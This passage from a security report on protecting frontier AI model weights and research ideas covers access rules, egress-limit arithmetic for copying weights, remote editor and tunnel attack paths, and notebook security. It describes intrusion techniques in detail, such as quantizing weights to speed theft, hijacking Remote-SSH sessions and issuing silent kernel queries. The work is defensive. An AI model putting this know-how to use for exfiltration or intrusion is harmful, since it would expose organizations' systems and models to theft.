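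The access rules would make ordinary research hard to staff if a company took them literally. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances, meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. So a researcher who only writes code for the outer network would need a custodian's clearance or an escort all day. A later version of the rules will probably have to separate the rooms where people write code from the rooms that hold the weights.

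The draft also keeps two-party authorization for operations on the weights, and one of the two people must be a custodian. One suggested way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, training one model across several sites may be impractical. The screening depends on detecting data designed to sabotage a model, and they do not know whether anyone can do this reliably. They also have not chosen a speed for the egress limit or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Even with signed code, an attacker might combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current accelerators lack a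 mechanism to prevent this.

It isn't safe to assume that any company works this way today. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. They are now more optimistic about data centers that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for these centers that companies could build with proven technology. The design relies on fixed software and limited connections, but researchers change their software every day, so it does not solve their problem.

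### How long it takes to copy a model

The value of an egress limit depends on how long copying takes under it. As an illustration, suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, or two bytes. The weights then fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the connection speed gives the copying time. The table compares the weights with a training recipe of 5 kilobytes, about two pages of notes and settings.

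| Way out | Speed | 2 TB of weights | 5 kB training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network connection | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 0.04 milliseconds |
| Connection with an egress limit | 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4 milliseconds |
| Encoded text on a screen | 9 kB, ten times a second | 257 days | One image, a tenth of a second |

The last route applies when a connection carries only screen images, as a virtual desktop can. Malware on the server displays the file as text, and malware on the laptop captures the images and decodes them.

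At 1 Gbit/s, an attacker who starts in the evening has copied the whole model before anyone arrives for work. At 10 Mbit/s, the copy takes more than two weeks, and if the security team notices and blocks it after a day, the attacker has about 5% of the weights. A slow connection therefore helps most when someone is monitoring it, although if the copy takes 257 days, the company may have replaced the model before it finishes.

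An attacker who can run code where the weights are held could shorten these times by first rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which often leaves a usable model and divides every time by four. The screen route then takes about 64 days. An attacker with ten hijacked sessions could also copy ten parts at once if the limit applies to each session separately. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by placing the limit on the enclave's boundary, where all the traffic shares it, and by enforcing it in hardware that an intruder cannot reconfigure with stolen administrator rights.

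A low cap also restricts legitimate work. To make a 2-terabyte copy take a full year, the company would have to limit the whole enclave to about 63 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 10,000 English words a second, enough for many people typing prompts but perhaps not for a large fleet of models doing automated research. Moving a checkpoint to another site over the network would also take a year, so under the draft, staff would carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a summary of many results.

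The specialists RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic suggests both could be right about different clusters. A cap works well where the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave, which Thiergart and colleagues make an explicit condition, but badly where researchers routinely export large files.

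### Why egress limits do little for ideas

Egress limits protect model weights far better than they protect research methods. The recipe in the table is two pages of text, and it can be copied out in a tenth of a second or less by every route. No practical cap can prevent this, because a connection too slow to carry two pages would be too slow for any work.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call this the lack of a "size defense". Their report for RAND draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, and extends the five levels from weights to the techniques that improve AI systems. Some of the most valuable techniques are the easiest to pass on. Participants said the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

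Ideas are also harder than weights to confine to a few servers, because they are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could isolate its ideas completely. They recommend dividing the research into compartments so that no single account or employee can reach all of it. At their third level, companies also control the clipboard and screen capture on researchers' devices, and at the fifth they forbid remote work on protected ideas.

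A thief can run a model from stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen recipe. A recipe may still be worth more to a well-equipped competitor, because it can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably choose a high security level for weights and a lower one for ideas.

### Interpretability and debugging

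Interpretability researchers need to look inside a model. They try to explain how it produces its answers by examining its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They decide what to examine next based on what they have just found, and debugging a failed training run is similar. If every new script has to wait for review and a signature, a check that takes ten seconds in a notebook might take a day.

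An egress limit adds to the difficulty because activations are large. If each layer of a model produces 10,000 16-bit numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), one layer's activations take up 20 kilobytes per token. The cap of 63 kilobytes a second could then carry them for only about three tokens a second, which is too slow for a researcher who wants to study millions of tokens on another machine.

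Defenders of restricted access can reply that code may need to read the weights without a person needing to copy them. RAND holds that most uses of weights do not require flexible access to the full files. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place interpretability inside the enclave, where the analysis runs next to the weights and only its results leave. A signed program can also accept settings, so reviewers might approve one tool that switches off any chosen part of a model and reports how the answers change. A researcher could then run it thousands of times without another review.

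This reply covers routine measurements better than new methods, because someone inventing a technique does not yet know which tool to ask for. A more flexible tool is also more like the shell it replaced. For example, a program that returns any requested set of weights would let a patient attacker rebuild the weight file, slowed only by the egress limit. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether their checks on approved code are feasible for interpretability.

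Researchers can also develop a method on a less sensitive model, where they may use notebooks freely, and submit it for review only once it works. This probably suits much of the work, and it gives reviewers fewer, better-tested programs. It does not help with a fault that appears only in the largest model.

For those faults, a company below SL5 can make an exception. Two people approve a session of a few hours on the affected machines, the egress limit stays in force, and someone watches the commands. The researcher gets the direct access needed to work on the fault, and a hijacked session has little time to copy anything large. RAND rules out some such exceptions at SL5. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production failure, so the company has to accept a longer outage.

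## Remote editors over SSH and tunnels

The SL5 draft bans remote editors from the machines that hold protected weights. On the rest of a cluster, researchers may use them all day, because editing a remote folder feels almost like editing a local one. A common choice is Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) with Remote-SSH, an add-on that connects the editor to another machine over SSH. Remote-SSH installs a program on the cluster and keeps a two-way channel open to the researcher's laptop, so it requires more trust between the two machines than typing commands over SSH does.

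### How a Remote-SSH session works

The researcher chooses a machine in VS Code on the laptop. VS Code then runs the laptop's ordinary SSH program, which signs in with whatever key, certificate or password the cluster requires. Microsoft's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks* explains that the editor makes two connections. It uses one to send a setup script that installs or starts VS Code Server, the program that does the editor's work on the remote machine, and the other to carry traffic between that server and the editor window on the laptop.

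By default, the remote machine downloads VS Code Server from the internet. If the cluster blocks such downloads, VS Code can download the server to the laptop and copy it over the SSH connection, according to Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH*.

VS Code Server listens on a network port, a numbered address that programs use to reach one another. The port accepts connections only from the same machine, so the laptop reaches it by port forwarding, in which the editor connects to a port on the laptop and SSH carries the data to the port on the cluster. On a shared login node, other users' programs can also try to connect to the port, so the server rejects connections that lack a random key, which it stores in a file that only the researcher's account can read. On Linux and macOS, researchers can replace the port with a Unix socket, a connection point that the operating system reserves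 for one user.

Once the window is connected, the debugger, the terminal and most extensions run on the cluster. Themes and a few other extensions that affect only the window run on the laptop. The researcher can forward more ports, for example to view a dashboard of training curves in the laptop's browser.

The laptop doesn't need a copy of the source code, which is an advantage if someone steals the machine. But the editor doesn't prevent copying, and Microsoft's tips include instructions for mirroring a remote folder to the laptop, for researchers who want to use local tools on the files.

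According to *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post on the blog of the cloud company Fly.io, the server program that the setup script installs can browse the file system, edit any file, start its own shells and keep itself running. The post hints that security people would call such a program a RAT, or remote access trojan. A researcher with a shell can already do all of these things, so the server adds no rights on the cluster. It mainly adds a channel back into a program on the laptop.

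JetBrains, the maker of PyCharm, puts even more of the editor on the remote machine. The full editor runs there without a window, and a thin client on the laptop displays it. The attacks described below concern VS Code and Cursor, an editor derived from VS Code, and may not apply to JetBrains editors.

A simpler option is to run an editor such as Vim on the cluster through a plain terminal, so that the laptop only displays text. Terminal programs have had security flaws too, but this setup gives a hostile server far fewer ways to attack the laptop. Emacs users can keep their editor on the laptop and use its Tramp feature, which edits remote files by sending ordinary shell commands over SSH.

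### From the remote machine to the laptop

Microsoft tells users to connect only to machines they trust. It warns on the extension's download page, *Visual Studio Code Remote*, that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to "execute code on your local machine".

An attacker who controls a server can sometimes run commands on the computer of a developer connected to it. *Vibe Hacking* describes a case from a red-team exercise, an authorized attack that tests an organization's defenses, run by the security company Calif. Calif took over a server that was supposed to be completely isolated and found that a developer was using it through Cursor. A malicious extension on the server could make the editor open a terminal on the developer's own computer and type commands into it. The attack worked with the default settings of both Cursor and VS Code, and it gave Calif a path into the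 internal network.

The server's isolation failed because the developer's computer could reach both the server and the internal network. A firewall can stop a server from opening connections to the office, but the developer had already opened one from the office to the server.

On a training cluster, the same attack could start with a poisoned Python package. Code in a training job usually runs under the researcher's account, so it can write to the researcher's home folder, where VS Code Server keeps its extensions. The package could plant an extension there that runs the next time the researcher connects. An intruder with administrator rights on a shared login node could do this to everyone who connects to it. An organization that isolates risky jobs should therefore not let researchers connect to those jobs with Remote-SSH from their everyday laptops.

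Calif suggests that the editor should ask the user before a remote extension opens a local terminal or types into one. It also says that other attack routes probably exist and that Microsoft has suggested it will not change the extension. Watching the server's extension folder for changes may catch a careless attacker, but Calif considers this weak protection once an intruder fully controls the server. For now, the dependable defense is to control which machines researchers may connect to.

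### From the laptop to the cluster

VPNCentral's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* describes an attack in the opposite direction, from the laptop to the remote machine, which the security researcher Suman Kumar Chakraborty disclosed in 2026. VS Code saves its setup script in a temporary folder on the laptop before sending it to the remote machine. Malware running with the user's rights can change the script there, and VS Code does not check it before the remote machine runs it. The added commands then run on the cluster under the user's account. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the user signs in as usual.

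Chakraborty demonstrated the attack on local servers, on virtual machines at Microsoft and Amazon, and with Cursor. Remote-SSH has more than 34 million installs, according to VPNCentral. Chakraborty says Microsoft closed the report because the behavior was consistent with the product's design. VPNCentral found no patch.

Microsoft's position is defensible because signing the setup script would block only one of several routes of attack. Malware with the user's rights could also add a local extension, change the editor's settings or substitute its own SSH program. The disclosure is still a useful example of how malware already on a researcher's machine can exploit the researcher's own connection.

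VPNCentral recommends sending such connections through a hardened jump host (also called a bastion), but this helps only with some bastions. Isambard's, for example, forwards encrypted SSH connections without decrypting them, so a tampered script would pass through undetected. A jump host separates the laptop from the cluster more effectively if the editor runs on the jump host and the laptop only displays it, as with a virtual desktop.

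VPNCentral also suggests watching the server for unexpected commands soon after a Remote-SSH login. The genuine script runs many commands, so the security team has to know the normal setup before it can recognize an altered one.

### What malware can do with SSH credentials

If a researcher uses one SSH key everywhere, anyone who steals the key file can log in to every machine that accepts it. Microsoft therefore recommends a separate key for development machines.

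A passphrase encrypts the key file, so a thief has to crack the passphrase before using the key. In VS Code, the buttons for pulling and syncing code can hang if the key has a passphrase. Microsoft's suggested workarounds include using a key without one, which prevents the hang but leaves the key file unencrypted.

Researchers who protect their SSH key with a passphrase often run an SSH agent, a background program (unrelated to AI agents) that holds the unlocked key in memory and signs login requests with it. VS Code adds the key to the agent automatically. Malware running with the user's permissions may not be able to copy the key out of the agent, but it can use the agent to log in to the cluster.

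A hardware key that requires a touch prevents these silent logins. But Remote-SSH makes two connections, so opening one window may take two touches, and researchers may look for a way around this. On macOS and Linux, SSH can run several sessions over one shared connection. Microsoft recommends this for people tired of entering passwords or codes, and for clusters that might otherwise send the editor's two connections to different login nodes. Its sample settings keep the shared connection open for 600 seconds after the last session ends. During that time, malware on the laptop can start a new session without a touch.

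Malware can also time its own login for when the researcher expects to touch the key. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the researcher can't see which login the touch approves.

Sessions can stay open after a short-lived certificate expires, because OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, checks the expiry time only when a connection opens. An intruder can also add their own key, which doesn't expire, to the account's list of accepted keys. Administrators can prevent this by configuring the cluster to accept only certificates and ignore the key lists in users' home folders. They can also issue certificates that forbid agent forwarding or work only from certain network addresses.

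| Login method | Malware that runs once | Malware that stays on the laptop | What makes the stolen credential useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file without a passphrase | Copies a working key | The same | Removing the public key from every server |
| Key file with a passphrase, plus an agent | Copies an encrypted file; may sign in while it runs | Records the passphrase or uses the agent | Removing the public key from every server |
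| Hardware key that needs a touch | Finds no usable key; may use an open shared connection | Uses shared connections or waits for a touch | The key can't be copied, but open sessions need closing |
| Key file with a 12-hour certificate | Copies both, unless a passphrase protects the key | Copies each new certificate | Expiry, if the servers accept only certificates |

SSH agent forwarding lets programs on the cluster use the SSH agent on the researcher's laptop. Researchers use it to fetch code from GitHub without storing a key on the cluster. The cluster sends each signing request to the laptop, which returns a signature. The private key never leaves the laptop, but while the researcher is connected, an intruder who controls their cluster account can also request signatures and use them to sign in as the researcher to any system that accepts the key. Anyone with administrator rights on the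 cluster machine can do the same.

Microsoft's example turns on agent forwarding for every machine the researcher connects to, with a note that users may want to limit it to particular ones. It is safer to give the cluster its own key that can read only the code repositories the project needs, because an intruder who steals that key can't use it to reach anything else. Researchers who forward their agent only to get through a bastion can instead use SSH's built-in jump option, which doesn't expose the agent to the bastion.

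### Extensions and workspace trust

An editor extension runs with the user's permissions. As the programmer Askar explains, it can start other programs, so installing a malicious extension amounts to running the attacker's code. On the laptop, such an extension can read SSH keys and documents. On the cluster, it can read the training code and any data or weights the researcher has access to.

An extension running on either the laptop or the server can reach the other machine. Microsoft tells extension developers that an extension on the laptop can read remote files through the editor's file interface, and Calif showed that an extension on the server can reach the laptop. An organization that reviews the extensions on only one of these machines therefore leaves a way into it through the other.

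Well-meant extensions can be dangerous too. Some start a small web server on the developer's computer, which JavaScript in a malicious web page can attack, as Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues (2024) explain in a study of 25,402 VS Code extensions. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) describes a bug in one extension that could have exposed developers' SSH keys if they visited a malicious website while the extension was running. Rakshitha (2026) reports critical flaws in several extensions with more than 125 million installs in total.

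Administrators can limit VS Code to approved extensions and publishers. They can also turn off automatic updates. This protects against a malicious release much as a minimum package age does, but it also delays fixes for flaws like the ones above.

Workspace Trust protects against a different danger, a project folder with harmful contents. When a researcher first opens a folder, VS Code asks whether they trust the people who wrote what's in it. If they decline, the folder opens in Restricted Mode, which lets them read the code without the editor running any of it. In this mode, the editor won't run the project's tasks or debugging setups, ignores some of the project's settings and disables extensions whose developers haven't marked them as safe for untrusted folders.

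A malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode. The mode also does not show whether the remote machine is compromised. To debug the code or use the disabled extensions, the researcher has to trust the folder, which turns the mode off. People who open several new repositories a week will probably click "trust" out of habit.

The barrier has also had security flaws. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) describes one that let a project run code despite the restrictions. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code mcp.json Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another, which Microsoft has since fixed, that let a malicious project run code once the user opened it. Researchers who need to examine highly suspicious code should open it on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and not from their everyday editor.

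### Tunnels through a vendor's relay

A tunnel lets a researcher work on the cluster without an SSH route into it. A command on a cluster machine starts VS Code Server and connects it to a relay in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researcher then connects to the relay from a desktop editor or a web page. According to Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels*, the editor's traffic is encrypted end to end.

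Because the cluster machine opened the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections treats the researcher's commands as replies and lets them in, and it would let in an intruder's commands the same way.

A tunnel also bypasses the bastion and any logging or blocking done there. A researcher may need a 12-hour certificate to sign in and start the tunnel, but the tunnel doesn't depend on that certificate. On Isambard, users start tunnels inside jobs, so the tunnel ends when the job does. On an ordinary server, Microsoft lets users install the tunnel as a permanent service.

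Both ends of the tunnel must be signed in to the same GitHub or Microsoft account. If that is the researcher's personal GitHub account, the company's sign-in rules don't apply to it, and the tunnel could still work after the company closes a departing employee's work account. A session token copied from the researcher's browser may also be enough to reach the cluster without an SSH key.

According to Microsoft's *Security* page for the underlying tunnel service, only the person who created a tunnel can use it by default. The owner can extend access to a GitHub organization, to everyone in the company's Entra tenant (its directory of Microsoft accounts) or to anyone without a sign-in. The owner can also issue tokens that work for whoever holds them and currently last 24 hours.

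The service can also publish a forwarded port as a web address, which is convenient for a training dashboard. Microsoft's relay then decrypts the web traffic before passing it on, so a dashboard opened this way does not have the end-to-end encryption that a company may rely on for its editor sessions.

### How state-linked intruders have used editor tunnels

Tunnels appeal to intruders for much the same reasons they appeal to developers. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in September 2024 that a Chinese espionage group called Stately Taurus had used VS Code's tunnel against government bodies in Southeast Asia. The group used it to run commands, deliver malware and steal files. A security researcher had described the technique a year earlier, but Unit 42 had not seen attackers use it before.

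Milenkoski and Martire, in *Operation Digital Eye*, describe intrusions at large IT service providers in Southern Europe in June and July 2024. They consider it highly likely that a group linked to China was responsible. The intruders broke in through web and database servers, then set up VS Code to open a tunnel whenever the computer started. They also added their own SSH keys to compromised machines. Defenders interrupted the attacks before the intruders could steal data.

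Milenkoski and Martire explain that tunnels are hard to spot because Microsoft signs VS Code, so application controls usually allow it, and because the traffic goes to Azure addresses that many firewalls permit. If Anthropic's allowlist of approved programs included VS Code for researchers, it would have the same problem unless it also restricted how VS Code may run.

Later cases show the method spreading. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* reports that TA415, a Chinese state-sponsored group, sent phishing emails to US government bodies, think tanks and universities in July and August 2025. The emails led victims to a script that downloaded VS Code from Microsoft, opened a tunnel and sent the attackers the code they needed to sign in. This gave the attackers lasting access without conventional malware.

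*Darktrace Identifies Campaign Targeting South Korea Leveraging VS Code for Remote Access* (Gould, 2026) describes a similar campaign that fits North Korean methods, though Gould does not consider the attribution definitive. *Tropic Trooper Pivots to AdaptixC2 and Custom Beacon Listener* (Chang and Singh, 2026) found that the group Tropic Trooper first installed a simpler backdoor on victims' machines. The group added a tunnel only when it judged a victim interesting, which suggests that it valued tunnels for sustained hands-on work.

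In each of these reports, the intruders had already run code on the victim's machine and used a tunnel to keep control of it. None of the reports involves a training cluster or the hijacking of a tunnel that a researcher had opened. They are therefore good evidence that tunnels make effective backdoors, but not that a researcher's own tunnel is easy to attack.

An intruder's tunnel is harder to detect on a cluster that allows tunnels. When many researchers use them every day, the security team has to tell the intruder's tunnel from hundreds of legitimate ones that use the same program and relay. On a cluster that bans tunnels, a single connection to the relay is a reason to investigate.

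### Settings that contain the risk

The most effective control on tunnels is to let cluster machines connect only to approved outside addresses. Microsoft publishes the domains its tunnel service uses, so an organization with looser rules can at least block those. Blocking them doesn't stop an intruder from using another company's relay or opening an outgoing SSH connection to their own server.

Attackers can also use approved addresses. Researchers usually need GitHub for code, but Chang and Singh found that Tropic Trooper's first backdoor received its commands through GitHub. A cluster can avoid this by fetching code from an internal copy of the repositories it needs and giving the machines that run jobs no direct connection to GitHub.

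MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, recommends policies that forbid anonymous access to Microsoft's tunnels, disable tunnels where nobody needs them, and accept only accounts from approved Entra tenants. Under the last policy, the company's own sign-in rules apply again. But Microsoft provides these policies for Windows, and training clusters generally run Linux, so the cluster itself has to rely mainly on the network rules to restrict tunnels. The policies can still keep employees' Windows computers from hosting tunnels.

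A company that allows tunnels can confine them to a few development machines and treat a tunnel anywhere else as an incident. MITRE ATT&CK lists signs of tunnel use, including connections to the relay's domains, editor programs started with tunnel options, and a settings file that VS Code leaves in the user's home folder.

Remote-SSH stops working if the SSH server forbids port forwarding entirely, but administrators can limit forwarding to ports on the login node itself. The editor then works, but malware on the laptop can't use forwarding to reach a notebook on another node or a storage server's control page. Anyone with a shell can still bypass this restriction by running a small relay program, so the cluster also needs firewalls between the login nodes and the systems that researchers have no reason to contact.

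Recording sessions at the bastion is difficult. A bastion that only forwards SSH can log who connected, when and how much data passed, but not what the user did. To record commands, it has to decrypt the session and open a second one to the cluster, which makes the bastion a more valuable target. Even then, a recorder designed for terminals captures keystrokes and printed text, while a remote editor sends file changes and terminal sessions through a forwarded port in its own format. Logs of the programs run and files accessed on the cluster are likely to be more useful for these sessions. The cluster should send these logs to a separate system so that an intruder on the login node can't erase them.

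Disposable remote machines limit how long an intruder's changes last. Each session starts in a new virtual machine or container (an isolated software environment), which the cluster deletes afterward. This removes any malicious extension or SSH key the intruder added, unless it was also stored elsewhere.

On most clusters, though, the home folder is on shared storage and appears on every machine the researcher uses. It normally holds VS Code Server, its extensions and the list of accepted SSH keys, so a fresh machine that loads the old home folder also loads whatever an intruder left there. To get the full benefit of disposable machines, the organization has to build the server and approved extensions into the machine's read-only image and attach only the project's files from shared storage. Those files can still contain malicious code, and a compromised disposable machine can attack the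 laptop while a session is open, just as a permanent one can.

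## Browser-based editors and hosted notebooks

A browser-based editor runs on a server, and the researcher uses it through a web page. A hosted notebook works the same way for documents with runnable cells. Either can replace both the SSH key on the laptop and VS Code's two-way channel to it, so the laptop needs to store little more than a cookie. But a few web services in front of the cluster start everyone's sessions and hold their credentials, so a flaw in one of them can expose many researchers at once.

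### From the browser to the container

code-server is a free program that runs VS Code on a server and displays it in a browser. Its maker, Coder, also offers a platform (itself called Coder) that creates and manages such workspaces for a whole company. An organization can install either on its own machines. GitHub Codespaces and Google Cloud Workstations are hosted alternatives that run in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Researchers whose accelerators are elsewhere still need a connection from the workspace to the cluster.

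Companies often put an identity-aware proxy, a gateway that checks the user and the device on each request, in front of such an editor. Google's version can apply rules based on the user's identity and groups and the device's security and location, according to Google Cloud's *Identity-Aware Proxy documentation*.

Suppose a researcher opens the editor's web address without a session cookie. The request goes to the proxy, which redirects the browser to the company's sign-in page. The researcher touches a security key, and the browser returns to the proxy with proof of the sign-in and receives a cookie. The proxy then checks whether the researcher's role permits this application and whether the laptop meets the device rules. If both checks pass, the proxy adds a signed header that names the user and forwards the request to the container that runs the editor.

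The proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it. Google Cloud's *Identity-Aware Proxy overview* tells customers to configure firewalls so that internal traffic can't bypass it, and to use signed headers. A malicious job on a compute node could try to connect directly to the editor's port, so a firewall should accept connections to that port only from the proxy. The editor, or a small program in front of it, should also reject requests without a valid signature.

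A proxy that checks every request protects a browser-based editor less than an ordinary website. Once the editor's page has loaded, it opens a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open and carries keystrokes, terminal output and results. The proxy normally checks only the request that opens the WebSocket. If a researcher's laptop fails its health check at noon, a terminal opened at nine may keep working unless the proxy closes connections after a set time.

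### The life of a workspace

A workspace is the machine or container behind the editor, with the researcher's tools and files. On Google Cloud Workstations, administrators write a configuration that specifies the machine, the editor and a container image (a template of the installed software), and each developer creates a workstation from it. The workstation runs on a temporary virtual machine, and a persistent disk keeps the developer's data between sessions, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Workstations overview*. Google manages the gateway and the controller that starts and stops the machines, but the machines run in the customer's project, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Workstations architecture*.

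Every start produces a fresh machine from the current image. Google recommends setting a session limit and updating the image so that developers get the latest patches, The Stack reports. A restart removes anything an intruder installed outside the persistent disk. That disk has the same weakness as a shared home folder, because startup scripts and editor extensions saved there carry over to the next machine.

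Deleting a workstation normally deletes its disk, but any snapshots the customer scheduled as backups can remain. After an attack, it is safer to start with an empty disk and copy back only the project files someone has checked than to restore a snapshot.

A new workspace needs credentials to read cloud storage and fetch code. For storage, it usually gets them from a metadata service, an internal address where the cloud provider issues short-lived keys for the role administrators have attached to the machine. Researchers therefore don't have to store a key on their laptops. But any program in the workspace, including malware, can request a key and then request another when the first expires, so restricting the role's permissions limits the damage more than shortening the key's lifetime.

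The platform typically passes a GitHub token into the workspace to give it access to code. By default, a codespace's token covers only the repository from which the researcher created it. github.dev, GitHub's lighter editor that runs entirely in the browser, had a much broader token when Askar examined it in 2023. An attacker who ran code in the editor could steal the token, then read all of the user's repositories and push changes to them. At a company whose repositories contain its training methods, the theft of such a broad token could do more harm than the loss of the workspace.

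### One cell's route through JupyterHub

JupyterHub is open-source software that gives each member of a group a separate notebook server. Several programs share the work, as JupyterHub's documentation explains:

1. The browser connects to a proxy, which handles encryption and forwards each request to the right program behind it.
2. A new visitor's request goes to the hub, which signs the researcher in, usually through an outside service such as the company's single sign-on.
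3. The hub's spawner starts a single-user server. This can be a process on the same machine, a container or, on a training cluster, a Slurm job on a compute node.
4. The hub gives the proxy a route to the new server, and the browser's traffic no longer passes through the hub.
5. When the researcher runs a cell, the page sends the code to the single-user server, which passes it to the kernel. The kernel is a separate process that executes the code and keeps its variables in memory.
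6. The kernel returns the output to the server, and the page displays it under the cell.

Jupyter's messaging specification defines the messages that pass between the server and the kernel. Code travels in an execute_request message on the "shell" channel. The kernel reports that it is busy, runs the code and publishes any text, plots or errors on a broadcast channel called IOPub. It then sends a reply and reports that it is idle. Each output includes a copy of the request's header, so the page can place it under the right cell. Separate channels carry shutdown commands and requests for typed input. Jupyter Server's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols* describes how the server combines these channels into one WebSocket to the browser.

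The server and kernel sign their messages with a shared key, so another user's program on the same node can't submit code without that key. The signature doesn't protect against someone with a copied browser cookie, because the server signs any message that arrives through a valid session.

Several pages can connect to one kernel, and all of them normally receive its broadcasts. Editors can use the protocol's "silent" option for background tasks. A silent request broadcasts no output, leaves no entry in the history and doesn't advance the cell counter, but its reply can still return values. An intruder in the session could use silent requests to query a running kernel, including a model already loaded into memory, while the researcher's notebook looks unchanged. An organization that wants a record of the code people run has to log it at the server or kernel, because the notebook file may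 not contain it.

### Why access to a kernel equals access to a shell

A notebook kernel is an ordinary process that can read files, open network connections and start other programs. In Python notebooks, a line that begins with an exclamation mark runs as a shell command. Jupyter Server's documentation advises treating permission to execute code as equivalent to having all other permissions. Removing the terminal button from JupyterLab therefore does little to restrict an attacker who can run notebook code.

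Jupyter Server can control read, write and execute permissions separately, but this is off by default, so every signed-in user can do everything. Turning it on makes sense when some colleagues only need to look at results. Researchers who have to run cells will still have command-line access.

JupyterHub's documentation describes its simplest configuration as "not too dissimilar to an advanced ssh server". When JupyterHub runs notebooks as batch jobs, they can access all the data and software the user normally can. If a company forbids SSH to protect its model weights but lets notebooks open the same storage, users can still reach the weights through a notebook. Running notebooks in containers can limit this access, provided administrators attach only the folders a project needs.

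### The identity a notebook runs under

On a company's own cluster, a notebook kernel usually runs under the researcher's account, and file permissions limit what it can read. On a managed cloud service, the kernel also has a cloud identity, which may belong to the researcher or to something else, depending on the service.

Amazon SageMaker runs notebook code under an execution role, a set of permissions that administrators attach to a notebook or a user's profile. Google's Vertex AI Workbench uses a service account, an identity that belongs to software. In both, the code has the permissions of the role or account, which may differ from those of the person running it. If 20 researchers share one role that covers all their projects, an attacker who hijacks one notebook can read the data from every project, and the storage logs may record only the role. SageMaker customers can avoid this by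 giving each profile its own role.

Google's defaults also need checking. If nobody chooses a service account, a Workbench instance uses the project's default one, which in older Google Cloud organizations can often change almost anything in the project. Colab Enterprise, another Google notebook service, can instead run code under the user's own credentials. The logs then show who ran the code, but the notebook can reach everything that person can, including unrelated projects.

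For sensitive work, a separate role for each project is usually the better choice. The role might allow reading one dataset and writing to one output folder. It should not allow starting jobs under a more powerful role, because an intruder could then submit a job that does what the notebook can't. This restriction is easy to miss, since notebooks often need permission to pass some role to the training jobs they start.

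### Cookies and per-user web domains

A Jupyter server that runs without JupyterHub creates a random token when it starts and prints a web address containing it. Anyone with that address can run code in the session, including someone who finds the link in a chat or log. The browser stores a cookie after the first visit. JupyterHub has rejected tokens in web addresses by default since version 5.0.

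JupyterHub gives the browser one cookie for the hub and another for the researcher's own server. According to JupyterHub's documentation on sign-in, both last 14 days by default, compared with 12 hours for an Isambard SSH certificate. After the hub's cookie expires, the server's cookie can still open a running server. The server checks the token in its cookie with the hub and may reuse the result for five minutes. Closing the browser tab doesn't revoke the token. Logging out does, but a stolen copy might still work until the server checks again.

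Closing an employee's company account may not end the session either. According to the same documentation, few of JupyterHub's sign-in add-ons check again with the company's identity provider. OAuthenticator, a widely used add-on, checks again when the user does something on the hub more than five minutes after the last check.

Browsers separate sites by domain, so a script on one site normally can't read pages from another. By default, JupyterHub serves the hub and every researcher's server from a single domain, so the browser treats them all as one site. If a researcher opens a page from a colleague's compromised server, a script on that page can send requests to the researcher's own server with the researcher's cookies and run code there.

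JupyterHub normally lets only a server's owner open its pages, which blocks the simplest version of this attack. This protection can fail if researchers share servers or can change the software that runs their own servers. Researchers can safely install packages for their kernels, but the notebook server should run in a separate environment that they can't modify.

Per-user domains solve the problem more reliably by giving each server its own address, such as alice.jupyter.example.org. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* says the software does not guarantee that users are protected from one another without per-user domains. These domains need a wildcard domain record and usually a matching certificate, which some institutions can't provide. JupyterHub's defaults are meant for "semi-trusted" users, a term that could reasonably describe a company's researchers but not an attacker who has taken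 over one of their accounts.

### Notebook files that carry scripts

A notebook file stores its outputs along with its code, and an output can contain HTML and JavaScript, which interactive plots depend on. A script that runs in the notebook page can use the researcher's session, so a malicious file could run code on the cluster as soon as the researcher opens it.

Jupyter tries to prevent this by checking whether the current user produced the output. When a researcher runs and saves a notebook, the server stores a signature of its contents. If the signature matches when someone next opens the file, the scripts in its outputs may run. Otherwise Jupyter removes dangerous HTML and blocks the scripts. A colleague's notebook is untrusted until the reader reruns it or chooses "Trust Notebook" in the menu. Rerunning a suspicious notebook to inspect it is unsafe, because its code runs with all the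 reader's permissions.

### Vulnerabilities of 2025 and 2026

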